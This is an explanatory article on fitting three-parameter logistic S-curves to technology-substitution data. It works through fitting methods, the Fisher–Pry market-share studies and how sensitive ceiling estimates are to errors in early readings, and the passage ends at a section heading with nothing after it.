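# Forecasting technology substitution with logistic S-curves: how the three-parameter curve is fitted and where it fails

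## The logistic curve and how it is fitted to data

The logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that describes growth towards a limit. It rises almost exponentially at first, climbs fastest halfway to the limit and then flattens out. Population researchers used it first. Since the 1950s economists and engineers have also applied it to technologies, such as hybrid corn spreading across the American states or a new kind of furnace replacing older ones in a country's steel production. Forecasters fit the curve to past data and extend it to predict later years.

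Most of these applications concern substitution, the replacement of an older technology by a newer one that meets the same need. For example, personal computers have long since replaced typewriters, as Langrené, Liu and colleagues note in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026). A forecaster in 1985 might have had a table showing what share of offices typed their letters on a computer in each of the previous five years. The forecaster would want to know when computers would reach half of all offices, how long the changeover would take, and what share of offices would eventually switch, since some might keep a typewriter for good. A logistic curve has one parameter for each of these unknowns: the midpoint (t0), the rate (α) and the ceiling (M). Fitting the curve means finding the values of M, α and t0 that bring it closest to the data, and there is more than one reasonable way to define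 "closest".

Other S-shaped curves exist, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, prefer the logistic because its parameters are easy to interpret and to estimate from data.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst developed the logistic curve as a law of population growth in three papers, of 1838, 1845 and 1847 (Bacaër, 2011, *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*). Other scholars forgot his work, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently derived the same formula in 1920 while studying the United States census (Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). Demographers no longer use the curve to predict human populations, according to the article *Pierre-François Verhulst and the logistic law of population*.

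### The equation behind the curve

Verhulst started from a population with plenty of good land, which grows by a constant percentage each year. When the good land runs out, growth slows. He conceded in 1845 that one could make infinitely many assumptions about how it slows, and he took the simplest, that the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises. With N for the level reached at time t, that assumption reads:

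dN/dt = αN(1 − N/M)

Pearl and Reed described the same equation in words, saying that growth is proportional to both the number already there and the room still left. For office computers, N is the number of machines already at work, which other offices see and copy, and the bracket represents the offices that do not yet have one. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, calls the same two ingredients indispensable: something that can multiply and a niche of limited size. He estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of these curves. The equation has no term for a rival product whose sales help or hinder growth. Modelling that effect takes linked growth equations, one for each product.

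Solving the equation takes a few lines. Move everything that contains N to the left and split the fraction:

dN/N + dN/(M − N) = α dt

Integrating both sides gives ln(N/(M − N)) = αt + c, where c is a constant. At the moment when N is exactly half of M, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the logarithm is zero. Call that moment t0. Then c = −αt0, and

ln(N/(M − N)) = α(t − t0)

Taking exponentials and solving for N gives the logistic curve:

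N(t) = M / (1 + exp(−α(t − t0)))

The ceiling M is the level that the curve approaches but never reaches. It has the same units as N, such as machines, tonnes, or per cent of a market.

The rate α sets the pace of growth. While N is far below M, the bracket in the growth equation is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential and the level doubles every ln 2/α, or about 0.69/α. The statistician G. Udny Yule, in a 1925 address that Shulman excerpts, stressed that the percentage growth rate of a logistic falls from the very start. He concluded that a series whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, apart from passing disturbances, is not on a simple logistic path.

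The midpoint t0 is the date of fastest growth in absolute terms. The growth rate αN(1 − N/M) is a parabola in N that peaks at N = M/2, where it equals αM/4.

Forecasters usually quote the pace as a length of time instead of a rate. The ratio N/(M − N) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so its logarithm rises by 2 ln 9, or ln 81, between those levels. The 10–90% duration is therefore ln 81/α, or about 4.39/α. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, write the curve with this duration in place of α because a span of years has a plain physical meaning. Marchetti and Nakicenovic instead use the time from 1% to 50%, which is ln 99/α, or about 4.60/α, so quoted durations for the same curve can differ slightly.

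The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint t0, so its levels at equal times before and after t0 add up to the ceiling M. A forecaster who can date the moment of fastest growth can therefore estimate the ceiling by doubling the level at that date. Yule called this symmetry a limitation whose validity only experience could settle. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, assembled 120 historical growth records, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and found them systematically asymmetric. The curve that predicted held-out data best replaces N/M in the growth equation with (N/M) raised to a power of about 2/3. On that curve growth peaks at roughly 46% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is about 2.15 times the level at the peak. This raises a ceiling estimated from a single midpoint reading by about 8%, a modest correction but always an upward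 one.

For example, with M = 100, α = 0.5 per year and t0 = 10, the level is 4.7 in year 4, 11.9 in year 6, 26.9 in year 8 and 50 in year 10. The early doubling time is 1.4 years, the steepest slope is 12.5 units a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 takes 8.8 years, from year 5.6 to year 14.4. An exponential with the same rate would grow by a factor of 2.7 every two years, while the logistic grows by factors of 2.5, 2.3 and 1.9 over successive two-year intervals from year 4 to year 10. With data this clean, the slowdown is visible well before the midpoint.

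### What to count

Before fitting the curve, the forecaster has to decide what N measures. For a new product, Modis considers it obvious that N should be cumulative sales, because the market will eventually fill. For world population, it is equally obvious that N should be the number of people alive each year, not the sum of the yearly counts.

Companies fall between products and institutions. Modis fitted logistic curves to both Microsoft's quarterly revenue and its cumulative revenue. The quarterly curve levels off at a steady revenue, while the cumulative curve implies that quarterly revenue will rise, peak and decline to nothing, as it does for a single product. Modis favoured the cumulative version and thought Microsoft might have earned about half of its eventual total by 2007, which would have put its annual revenue near its peak. Its annual revenue has grown several-fold since. No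 statistic computed from the data up to 2007 would have settled the choice, which depended on whether Microsoft resembled a product or an institution.

### A straight line through the logits

The oldest shortcut for fitting a logistic uses the equation ln(N/(M − N)) = α(t − t0) directly. If the forecaster knows or assumes M, the left-hand side can be calculated for each reading, and the right-hand side is a straight line in time. If f is the share N/M, the left-hand side equals ln(f/(1 − f)), the logit of f. Plotting the logit against time is called the logit transform, which many authors know as the Fisher–Pry transform.

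*Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model* (Nakicenovic, 1979) describes a program that carries out the procedure. The program converts the absolute figures for competing products into shares of the total and computes the logit of each share. It then fits the line αt + β to the logits by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the data points and the line. The slope is α, and t0 is the date at which the line crosses zero, −β/α.

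With M = 100, the logits of the four readings are −3.01, −2.00, −1.00 and 0.00. They rise by almost exactly 1 every two years. Least squares gives a slope of 0.50 and an intercept of −5.01, which puts the midpoint at 10.0. The fit recovers both parameters, apart from a tiny error caused by rounding the readings to one decimal.

It recovered them because the assumed ceiling was right. The table shows the same exercise with a ceiling that is too low and one that is too high.

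| Year | Level N | Logit if M = 60 | Logit if M = 100 | Logit if M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | −2.47 | −3.01 | −3.73 |
| 6 | 11.9 | −1.40 | −2.00 | −2.76 |
| 8 | 26.9 | −0.21 | −1.00 | −1.86 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 1.61 | 0.00 | −1.10 |
| Fitted α | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fitted t0 | | 7.9 | 10.0 | 12.4 |

With M = 60 the logits bend upwards, in steps of 1.07, 1.19 and 1.82. With M = 200 they bend downwards, in steps of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.76. A forecaster can therefore try several ceilings and keep the one that gives the straightest line. But the bend is slight when the ceiling is too high. The curve with a ceiling of 200 passes within about two units of every reading, and errors of around 5% in the data would hide its difference from the true curve.

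The problem mostly disappears in market-share studies, where it is natural to assume that the newcomer ends up with the whole market, so M is 100%. Fisher and Pry made that assumption in the 1970 study that gave the transform its other name. Even then, the regression has to leave out any reading at or above the assumed ceiling, however reliable, because its logit does not exist.

### Percentage growth against level

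For machines sold or electricity generated there is no natural 100%, and the forecaster needs a method that estimates the ceiling as well. Dividing the growth equation by N gives one:

(1/N) dN/dt = α − (α/M)N

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate. For a logistic curve, plotting this rate against the level N gives a straight line with intercept α and slope −α/M. Yule considered this the fundamental property of the curve.

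In their online teaching module *Logistic Growth Model*, Lipkin and Smith turn the property into a fitting method and apply it to the United States census. They first estimate the slope dN/dt at each date by a symmetric difference, subtracting the reading before the date from the reading after it and dividing by the time between the two. For 1900, they subtract the 1890 population from the 1910 population and divide by 20. The first and last readings get no slope because each has a neighbour on only one side. They then divide each slope by the level at that date and plot the results against the levels. If the points lie roughly on a line, a logistic is a reasonable model. The line's intercept is then α, and the intercept divided by the size of the line's downward slope is M.

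For the four readings in the worked example, the symmetric difference in year 6 is (26.9 − 4.7)/4 = 5.55, which is 46.6% of that year's level. In year 8 it is (50 − 11.9)/4 = 9.53, or 35.4% of the level. The line through these two points has an intercept of 0.56 and a slope of −0.0075, which gives a ceiling of about 74.

This is a poor result for data without noise, and the cause is the spacing of the readings. Over four years the level grows more than fivefold, so a straight line between readings misrepresents the slope in the middle. It overstates the growth rate in year 6 (the true value is 44.0%) and understates it in year 8 (36.6%). The fitted line therefore falls too steeply and reaches zero too soon. With readings every year instead of every other year, the same method gives a ceiling of about 93. A better remedy is to take the difference of the logarithms of N, which measures percentage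 growth directly. From the original four readings, this gives growth rates of 43.6% in year 6 and 35.9% in year 8, hence α = 0.50 and M = 97. The midpoint follows from any single reading, since t0 = t − ln(N/(M − N))/α, and the reading in year 10 puts it at 9.9. All three estimates are within a few per cent of the true values. Wide spacing causes less error with the census, because the American population grew by only about 30% per decade between 1790 and 1910.

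Noise in real data causes two further problems. Differences between noisy readings are noisier than the readings, and dividing by a small early level magnifies the noise again. The level N also appears on both axes of the plot. If one year's reported level is too high, the point for that year moves to the right and its growth rate drops, because the forecaster divides by too large a number. Such errors add a false downward slope, and a steeper slope gives a lower estimate of the ceiling.

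In this regression, the early readings cluster near zero on the horizontal axis and determine the intercept, α. The slope, and with it the ceiling, depends mostly on the few largest readings at the far right.

### Nonlinear least squares

The most common modern practice avoids transforming the data at all. The forecaster looks for the M, α and t0 that minimise the sum of squared gaps between each reading Nᵢ, taken at time tᵢ, and the curve itself:

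S(M, α, t0) = Σ [Nᵢ − M/(1 + exp(−α(tᵢ − t0)))]²

No formula directly gives the parameters that minimise S, because they sit inside an exponential and a fraction. A computer starts from a guess, such as the parameters from a logit line or a growth-rate line, and calculates S. It then changes the three parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers S, and repeats until no small change helps. The search can stop at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a careful analyst restarts it from several guesses. For hard cases, Langrené and colleagues describe more elaborate methods such as genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate parameter sets and generate new ones from the best.

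The survey by Langrené and colleagues covers the Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products. The model has a parameter q for imitation, and it adds a parameter p for people who buy without copying anyone. When p is zero, the Bass model is a logistic with q in the role of α, and the ordinary least-squares method that Bass used in 1969 becomes the growth-rate regression with both sides multiplied by N. Experience with ordinary and nonlinear least squares on the Bass model therefore applies, at least roughly, to the logistic. The survey reports that ordinary least squares is quick and convenient when data are sparse but tends to underestimate q. Nonlinear least squares proved more robust in comparisons from the 1980s onwards and became the preferred standard. The survey also covers maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed purchases most probable.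 It gives more precise estimates in large samples, provided that the assumed probability distribution is correct.

Nonlinear least squares is the standard fitting method, but it is not reliable for forecasting. Wagenvoort found that fits to early data give highly variable forecasts and ceilings that are on average too low. This is partly because, while N is small, it is approximately M·exp(−αt0)·exp(αt). The early readings determine α and the product M·exp(−αt0), but a higher ceiling with a suitably later midpoint gives the same product. M can be estimated separately only from readings taken after growth has begun to slow.

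### Weights, and errors on each point

Minimising S gives a two-unit error the same weight at a level of 5, where it is 40%, as at a level of 50, where it is 4%. Errors in sales or output figures usually grow with the figures, so the largest and most recent readings dominate the fit.

Fitting the logits instead gives more weight to errors near the bottom and top of the curve. A small error δ in N shifts the logit by about δ·M/(N(M − N)). In the worked example, a one-unit error shifts the logit by 0.22 in year 4 but only 0.04 in year 10. Least squares squares these shifts, so the error in year 4 counts about thirty times as much. Marchetti and Nakicenovic warn that the transform makes the top and bottom of their plots very sensitive.

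With M held at 100, raising only the first reading from 4.7 to 5.7 lowers the logit regression's estimate of α by 0.03, while raising only the last reading from 50 to 51 increases it by just 0.006. Under least squares on the raw levels, also with M held at 100, the same changes lower the estimate by 0.009 and raise it by 0.012, so the last reading has the larger effect. Neither weighting is wrong in itself. The heavy weight that the logit regression gives the early readings is justified if they are accurate to a small fraction of a unit.

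The earliest market-share data are often inaccurate or atypical. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observe that a new technology usually begins on outside capital and gains share very fast, then slows once it has to fund itself, generally at 2% or 3% of the market. In their energy data, natural gas kept up the early pace until about 10%. A logit regression that includes the first 1% or 2% therefore gives the most weight to the years that are least useful for predicting the later pace. This is a good reason to start the regression only after the slowdown.

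Chi-square fitting makes the weights explicit. The forecaster attaches an error σᵢ to each reading, divides each miss by that error before squaring it, and minimises the total:

χ² = Σ [(Nᵢ − N(tᵢ))/σᵢ]²

A reading with a large σᵢ can lie far from the curve with little effect on the fit, while one with a small σᵢ pulls the curve towards it. If every σᵢ is the same, the fit is the same as that from nonlinear least squares. If σᵢ is proportional to N(M − N), the result is close to the logit regression, but the ceiling no longer has to be fixed beforehand. A forecaster who uses either method is therefore making a particular assumption about how large the errors are, even if nobody has checked it.

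Modis regards chi-square as the best technique, mainly because it lets the forecaster attach a confidence level to the result. However, the σᵢ have to be complete and correct, and nobody knows them outside settings like a roulette table, where probability theory supplies them. When Modis returned to his data on AIDS victims in the United States ten years after a first fit, the old figures had changed by up to 80%. Even perfect records would not help much, because the σᵢ have to cover real departures from the trend as well as counting mistakes. For instance, nobody received a Nobel prize for 1940, 1941 or 1942, and although those three zeros are certain, they are far from the trend in a curve of laureates over time. In practice, the forecaster therefore makes a rough estimate of the σᵢ.

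Modis also believes that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling, and that uncertain data make the bias worse. His remedy is to run several fits with different weights and, within reason, keep the one with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that weights recent data heavily. This is a rule of thumb rather than an estimator with known properties, and it will overshoot whenever the ordinary fit was right. A second analyst using the same data and program can also get a different ceiling, and can trace the disagreement only if the first published the weights.

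## Steel, paint and other replacements: fitting market shares when the ceiling is known

A market share cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster who expects a complete replacement only has to estimate the rate α and the midpoint t0. Fisher and Pry (1971) built a general forecasting method on this in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. A version of the method had circulated in 1970.

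Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, set out the assumptions behind it. Many technical advances consist of one way of meeting a need competing with another, and the new way often replaces the old one completely. The newcomer's share also grows, in percentage terms, in proportion to the amount of the old technology still left to replace. With f for that share:

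(1/f) df/dt = α(1 − f)

This is the logistic growth equation with M set to 1. Fisher and Pry also held that α stays constant once the replacement is under way. According to Marchetti and Nakicenovic, Fisher and Pry postulated that a replacement that has reached a few per cent will run to completion along the logistic curve. That is a strong claim, since most of the growth is then still to come.

With two parameters, two readings are enough for a forecast. Suppose a new product has 5% of its market in one year and 10% three years later. The logits are −2.94 and −2.20, so the line through them rises by 0.249 a year and reaches zero, a 50% share, 11.8 years after the first reading. If the true second share was 9% or 11%, the crossing moves to 14.0 or 10.3 years, which is a tolerable error for so little data.

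### Corn and locomotives

Economists had already fitted logistic curves to new technologies. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied hybrid seed, which comes from crossing separate strains of corn and yields more than traditional open-pollinated seed. He fitted a curve for each American state and for smaller districts within the states, summarized the differences between areas by starting date, rate and ceiling, and explained all three by profit.

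Griliches (1960) reports in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that farmers in parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that share until after 1948. Seed companies had gone first to the areas with the largest markets, and breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Once the seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where yields were already high. Hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on good land than on poor land.

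Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, counted firms instead of acres, for twelve innovations in four industries. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, writes that half the firms in an industry took five to ten years on average to begin using an important innovation. Mansfield assumed that the fraction of remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted, the innovation's profitability and the size of the investment. With some approximation, this leads to a logistic curve. Profitability and investment size accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the fitted rates.

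A count of the firms that have adopted a technology doesn't measure how far each one has switched. A railroad with one diesel locomotive counts as an adopter, but Mansfield found that more than 70% of a sample of 30 railroads took over eight years to switch completely. Fisher and Pry used market shares, which include this slower change within each firm.

### Seventeen replacements on one graph

Fisher and Pry collected data on 17 replacements. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) lists the 10–90% duration and the midpoint of each. The table gives nine of the replacements, with the rate α calculated from the duration.

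| New technology and old | 10–90% duration (years) | Midpoint | α per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 0.08 |
| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 | 0.10 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 0.10 |
| Sulfate for tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide for lead and zinc pigments | 26 | 1949 | 0.17 |
| Plastic for hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 | 0.18 |
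| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 0.23 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 0.27 |
| Basic oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 0.42 |

To compare replacements of such different speeds, Fisher and Pry put them on a common clock. They measured time from each midpoint in units of half the 10–90% duration. If τ is time on that clock, every logistic replacement follows the same equation:

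f/(1 − f) = 9^τ

The share is 10% at τ = −1 and 90% at τ = 1. The data from all 17 replacements lay close to this curve. The main outliers were for rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort went into supporting synthetic rubber.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because aligning each series at its own midpoint and scaling it by its own duration makes any S-shaped series pass near the same points. The graph therefore tests only the shape between those points and at the ends. Metcalfe points out that several other S-curves, such as the Gompertz and the log-normal, often summarise the same data about as well.

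The steel data are a better test because they cover two countries. The basic oxygen furnace, which blows oxygen through molten iron, made steel much faster than the open hearth, where burning gas heats a shallow bath of metal for hours. Marchetti and Nakicenovic reproduce Pry's 1973 graph of basic oxygen steel replacing open-hearth and Bessemer steel. After the logit transform, the points for the United States and West Germany fall on the same straight line, so the replacement had about the same rate and midpoint in both. Peterka shows that steel in the Soviet Union also followed a straight line, and suggests that the model may hold for planned economies too.

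Still, most of these fits describe substitutions after the fact. By the parameters in the table, basic oxygen had already reached about 78% in 1971, and most of the other substitutions had also passed their midpoints. The fit for plastic in cars was a forecast, with half the replacement due by 1981 and 90% by 1989, but cars are still mostly metal by weight.

### Why shares follow the curve when volumes do not

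Sales and output jump about with wars, recessions and fashions, and Peterka asks why shares are so much smoother. Part of the answer is simple algebra. Suppose that the new technology's volume V1 grows at a constant rate g1 and the old one's volume V2 at a constant rate g2. The ratio of their shares is the ratio of their volumes:

f/(1 − f) = V1/V2 = (V1(0)/V2(0)) · exp((g1 − g2)t)

The logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes is a straight line in time with slope g1 − g2. The share f is therefore exactly logistic, with α = g1 − g2 and a ceiling of 100%, even though both volumes are exponential and neither is levelling off.

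For example, suppose a new product starts with 5 units of a 100-unit market and grows continuously at 30% a year, while the old product starts with 95 units and grows at 5%. The old product initially outsells the new one 19 to 1. That ratio shrinks at a continuous rate of 25% a year, so their sales are equal after ln(19)/0.25, or about 11.8 years. By then each sells about 171 units, which is 34 times the new product's starting volume and about 80% more than the old product's. A manager who watched only the old product's sales would have seen about 12 years of steady growth while its share fell from 95% to 50%.

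Growth at 30% a year cannot last, but the line stays straight as long as the difference between the growth rates of the old and new products is constant. If a recession takes ten points off both rates, sales are lower than they would have been, but the shares do not change course. A share can therefore be predictable when the size of the market is not, but a forecast of the share is not a forecast of sales.

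It remains to explain why the difference should be constant. Peterka derives it from the way producers finance new capacity. Let p be the market price, c the cost of making one unit, and a the investment needed to add one unit of yearly capacity. A producer who puts the whole surplus into expansion grows at the rate (p − c)/a. If a is the same for both technologies, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price:

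α = (c_old − c_new)/a

If the new process saves $20 a tonne and a plant costs $100 per tonne of yearly capacity, α is 0.20 and the new process takes 22 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. Price fluctuations don't affect the shares. A newcomer with higher costs, such as the airship in Peterka's example, has a negative α and dies out whatever its starting share. The argument assumes that neither side receives outside capital on average, which is rarely true of a very young technology. It also assumes that buyers see the products as equivalent, although Peterka allows for quality by subtracting from the newcomer's cost any extra that buyers will pay for it.

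On this account α measures a gap between two competitors. Fisher and Pry likewise wrote, in a passage quoted in *Killer Technologies* (Coccia, 2019), that the speed of a replacement reflects the imbalance between the rivals and is not a simple measure of technical progress. A fitted rate does not show what causes the imbalance. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) models α as a combination of the working life of the old equipment, the time it takes to build the new, and the preferences of investors. Separating these requires extra information about the investors.

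Electricity is a recent example of logistic shares in a growing market. In *Electricity in international comparison*, Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025) applied the logit transform to the combined share of solar and wind in electricity generation from 2000 to 2024. They found roughly straight lines for Germany, the European Union, the United States, China, India and the world. Germany's total output stayed near 600 terawatt-hours a year, whereas China's rose from just over 1,000 to more than 10,000. Chinese fossil and nuclear generation grew as well, but solar and wind grew faster, much as in the example above. Kleidon and colleagues expect solar and wind to dominate because they are now the cheapest sources and their costs fall as production expands. The straight lines are weaker evidence for this, because solar and wind still supply well under half of the world's electricity, and at low shares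 a line that leads to 100% looks much like one that does not.

### Replacements that stop short

The readings of 5% and 10% from the start of this section fit a lower ceiling equally well. If the true ceiling is 50% of the market, the logistic curve through them has a rate of 0.270 and reaches half its ceiling after 8.1 years. The table compares the two forecasts.

| Years after the first reading | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 50% |
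|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 19% | 18% |
| 9 | 33% | 28% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% |

In year 6 the forecasts differ by one percentage point, which is within the error of many market surveys. Setting the ceiling at 100% makes the curve easy to fit, but it also means assuming from the start that the newcomer will eventually take the whole market.

Griliches did not assume a 100% ceiling for hybrid corn. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, it had levelled off at about 30 to 60% of the acreage, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. In the South he expected a ceiling of 70 to 80%. He also warned that ceilings change when breeders produce better hybrids or the market for corn improves. The ceilings did rise, and nearly all American corn is now hybrid, so an assumption of 100% would have been right in the long run, though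 wrong for western Kansas in 1960.

Some of the substitutions Fisher and Pry studied were never completed. Their curve puts synthetic rubber's share above 99% by 2020, yet natural rubber still has a large part of the world market, and aircraft tyres depend on it. They also included margarine as a replacement for butter. Margarine overtook butter in the United States, but Americans now eat more butter than margarine again.

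A share curve also does not show why a newcomer might stall. *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026) simulates people who use the old product, the new one or both. Every newcomer starts with the same small share, and the outcome depends on how hard it is to take up and keep using, which product the users of both prefer, and how much those users teach others. The model aims to reproduce lasting coexistence as well as full replacement. A simulation cannot show how often each outcome happens in real markets, but it gives reasons to doubt that a newcomer with a few per cent of the market will always take the rest.

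### A rate that changes on the way

Metcalfe sees no reason for α to remain constant. A new technology usually improves after its launch, and its price depends on how quickly suppliers can add capacity, which depends on demand. The old technology may improve too. Coccia describes how competition from steamships at first led to a series of improvements in sailing ships. Metcalfe therefore distinguishes the logistic law, which describes how shares change at each moment given the current advantage, from the logistic curve, which shares follow only if the advantage stays constant. If the advantage changes, the law can still hold while the shares follow a different S-shape.

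Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, allowed the effect of imitation to grow or weaken as the replacement proceeds, and illustrated the model with four medical innovations. Its growth equation can be written with one extra parameter, δ:

df/dt = α f^δ (1 − f)

When δ = 1, this is the Fisher–Pry equation. Imitation weakens as the product spreads if δ is less than 1 and strengthens if δ is greater than 1. The share grows fastest when it reaches δ/(1 + δ), which is one third of the market for δ = 0.5 and two thirds for δ = 2.

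The extra parameter makes a large difference to forecasts. If the share is 5% at the first reading and 10% three years later, it reaches 50% 11.8 years after the first reading with δ = 1, 19.6 years after it with δ = 0.5, and 5.8 years after it with δ = 2. On a logit plot, the line for δ = 0.5 flattens as the share grows, and its slope at 50% is less than a third of its slope at 5%. A forecaster would notice this eventually, but estimating δ from early data is about as hard as estimating a ceiling, so the model loses the advantage of having only two parameters.

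There is some direct evidence that early growth slows sooner than a logistic predicts. In *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2017) tested whether the early growth of 885 mobile phone models, 126 car models, 2,672 smartphone apps and 6,399 scientific fields was closer to an exponential or logistic curve or to a power law, in which the level is proportional to age raised to some power. The power law fitted better for 98.6% of the phones and 74.1% of the scientific fields, with cars and apps in between. Under a power law the percentage growth rate halves each time the age doubles, whereas under a logistic it is nearly constant at first.

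This is stronger evidence against the logistic for single products than for whole technologies. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the steady arrival of newer models, each of which makes a given phone less likely to stand out. Smartphones as a group did not face a new rival every few weeks as they replaced older phones.

### What belongs in the market

The choice of denominator for a market share can change the conclusion. Pry's graph compares basic oxygen with the open-hearth and Bessemer processes. Measured that way, the replacement was completed in the United States, where the last open hearths have closed. But the graph leaves out the electric arc furnace, which melts mainly scrap and now makes most American steel. As a share of all steel, basic oxygen rose, peaked and declined. A company deciding in 1973 whether to build a basic oxygen plant would have wanted a forecast of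 that share. With three processes in the market, the logit of a single share no longer has to follow a straight line, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic had to modify the model when they applied it to energy.

The fit also depends on the unit of measurement. To study the replacement of horses on American farms between 1920 and 1960, Coccia compares the number of tractors with the number of horses. But one tractor does the work of several horses. If it does the work of five, the ratio V1/V2 should be five times as large, which adds ln 5, or 1.61, to every logit. This leaves the slope unchanged but moves the midpoint earlier by 1.61/α, or eight years if α is 0.2. If tractors also become more powerful each year, the conversion factor rises and the slope changes too. The same problem arises with plastic and steel, because a kilogram of plastic may replace several kilograms of metal.

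### Which replacements get into the sample

Fisher and Pry's claim about a few per cent implies that a technology with, say, 3% of a market will almost always go on to take the rest. Testing this would require a list of every technology that reached 3%, including those that then stalled or disappeared. A collection of known replacements leaves out most of the failures, because few people compile decades of statistics on a product that never got past 4%. Coccia's cases exclude failures by definition, since he calls a technology a killer only if it destroys the use of established ones.

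Marchetti and Nakicenovic report consistently good fits in about 300 examples, but all of them come from energy systems, and many describe the same few fuels in different countries. The examples show that the logistic describes successful replacements well. They are of little help in forecasting a technology that has just reached 3%, because the forecaster also needs to know how many others got that far and went no further.

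## Simulated data and early forecasts: how well the ceiling can be estimated from part of a curve

When the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster has to estimate it from the part of the curve observed so far. With real data, the forecaster can check that estimate only after growth has ended, when the true ceiling becomes clear. An analyst who simulates the data knows the true ceiling from the start and can measure the error in each estimate.

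### Three readings and a ceiling

The logistic curve has three parameters, so the smallest possible exercise uses three readings. Suppose that they are equally spaced in time, and call their reciprocals z0, z1 and z2. The reciprocal of a logistic curve has a simple form:

1/N = 1/M + (exp(αt0)/M) · exp(−αt)

This is a constant, 1/M, plus a term that shrinks by the same factor from each reading to the next. Subtracting 1/M from the three reciprocals therefore leaves a geometric sequence, in which the product of the outer terms equals the square of the middle one:

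(z0 − 1/M)(z2 − 1/M) = (z1 − 1/M)²

After multiplying out, the squares of 1/M cancel, and the ceiling is

M = (z0 + z2 − 2·z1)/(z0·z2 − z1²)

The worked example from the first section had M = 100, α = 0.5 and t0 = 10. Its levels in years 4, 6 and 8 are 4.74, 11.92 and 26.89, with reciprocals of 0.2109, 0.0839 and 0.0372. The formula returns the correct ceiling of 100, although the highest reading is only 27% of it. The table shows how the estimate changes if the reading in year 8 is slightly wrong and the other two are exact.

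| Reading in year 8 | Estimated ceiling | Estimated α | Estimated midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5 (5% too low) | 68 | 0.52 | 9.0 |
| 26.9 (exact) | 100 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 28.2 (5% too high) | 183 | 0.48 | 11.5 |
| 29.6 (10% too high) | 856 | 0.47 | 15.2 |

An error of 10% in one reading makes the ceiling more than eight times too high but changes the rate by only 7%.

This is because an exponential would fit these readings almost as well. From year 4 to year 6 the level grows by a factor of 2.51. If it grew by the same factor again, it would reach 30.0 in year 8, but it reaches only 26.9. That shortfall of 3.1 units is the only evidence of a ceiling in the three readings. If the year 8 reading is 10% too high, most of the shortfall disappears. If it is 11.4% too high, the shortfall disappears completely, so the denominator in the formula is zero and the estimated ceiling is infinite. With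 a larger error, the formula gives a meaningless negative ceiling.

Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, tabulates how far a logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows. When the curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the gap is f/(1 − f) of the curve's current level. The gap is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 25% at a fifth and 100% at the midpoint. Modis thinks most people would find a 25% gap unmistakable. A process that has just begun to depart clearly from an exponential should therefore have a ceiling about five times its present level.

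This is too optimistic about what a forecaster can detect. The 37% gap in year 8 of the example is measured from the exponential with the true rate and starting level, but the forecaster has to estimate both from the same readings. The exponential through the readings in years 4 and 6 grows a little more slowly, which removes more than two thirds of the gap.

Readings from later in the curve constrain the ceiling much better. In the next table, the first reading is always in year 4, and again only the last reading contains an error.

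| Years of the readings | Last level, % of true ceiling | Ceiling if last reading is 5% low | Ceiling if 5% high | Ceiling if 10% high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 27% | 68 | 183 | 856 |
| 4, 7, 10 | 50% | 85 | 119 | 144 |
| 4, 10, 16 | 95% | 94 | 106 | 112 |

Knowing the rate from elsewhere also reduces the error in the estimated ceiling, though the error can still be large. If the forecaster knows from another country that α is 0.5 and uses only the readings in years 4 and 8, a last reading that is 5% too high gives a ceiling of 126, compared with 183 when α is also estimated from the readings. A last reading that is 10% too high gives 164, compared with 856.

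### Thousands of simulated curves

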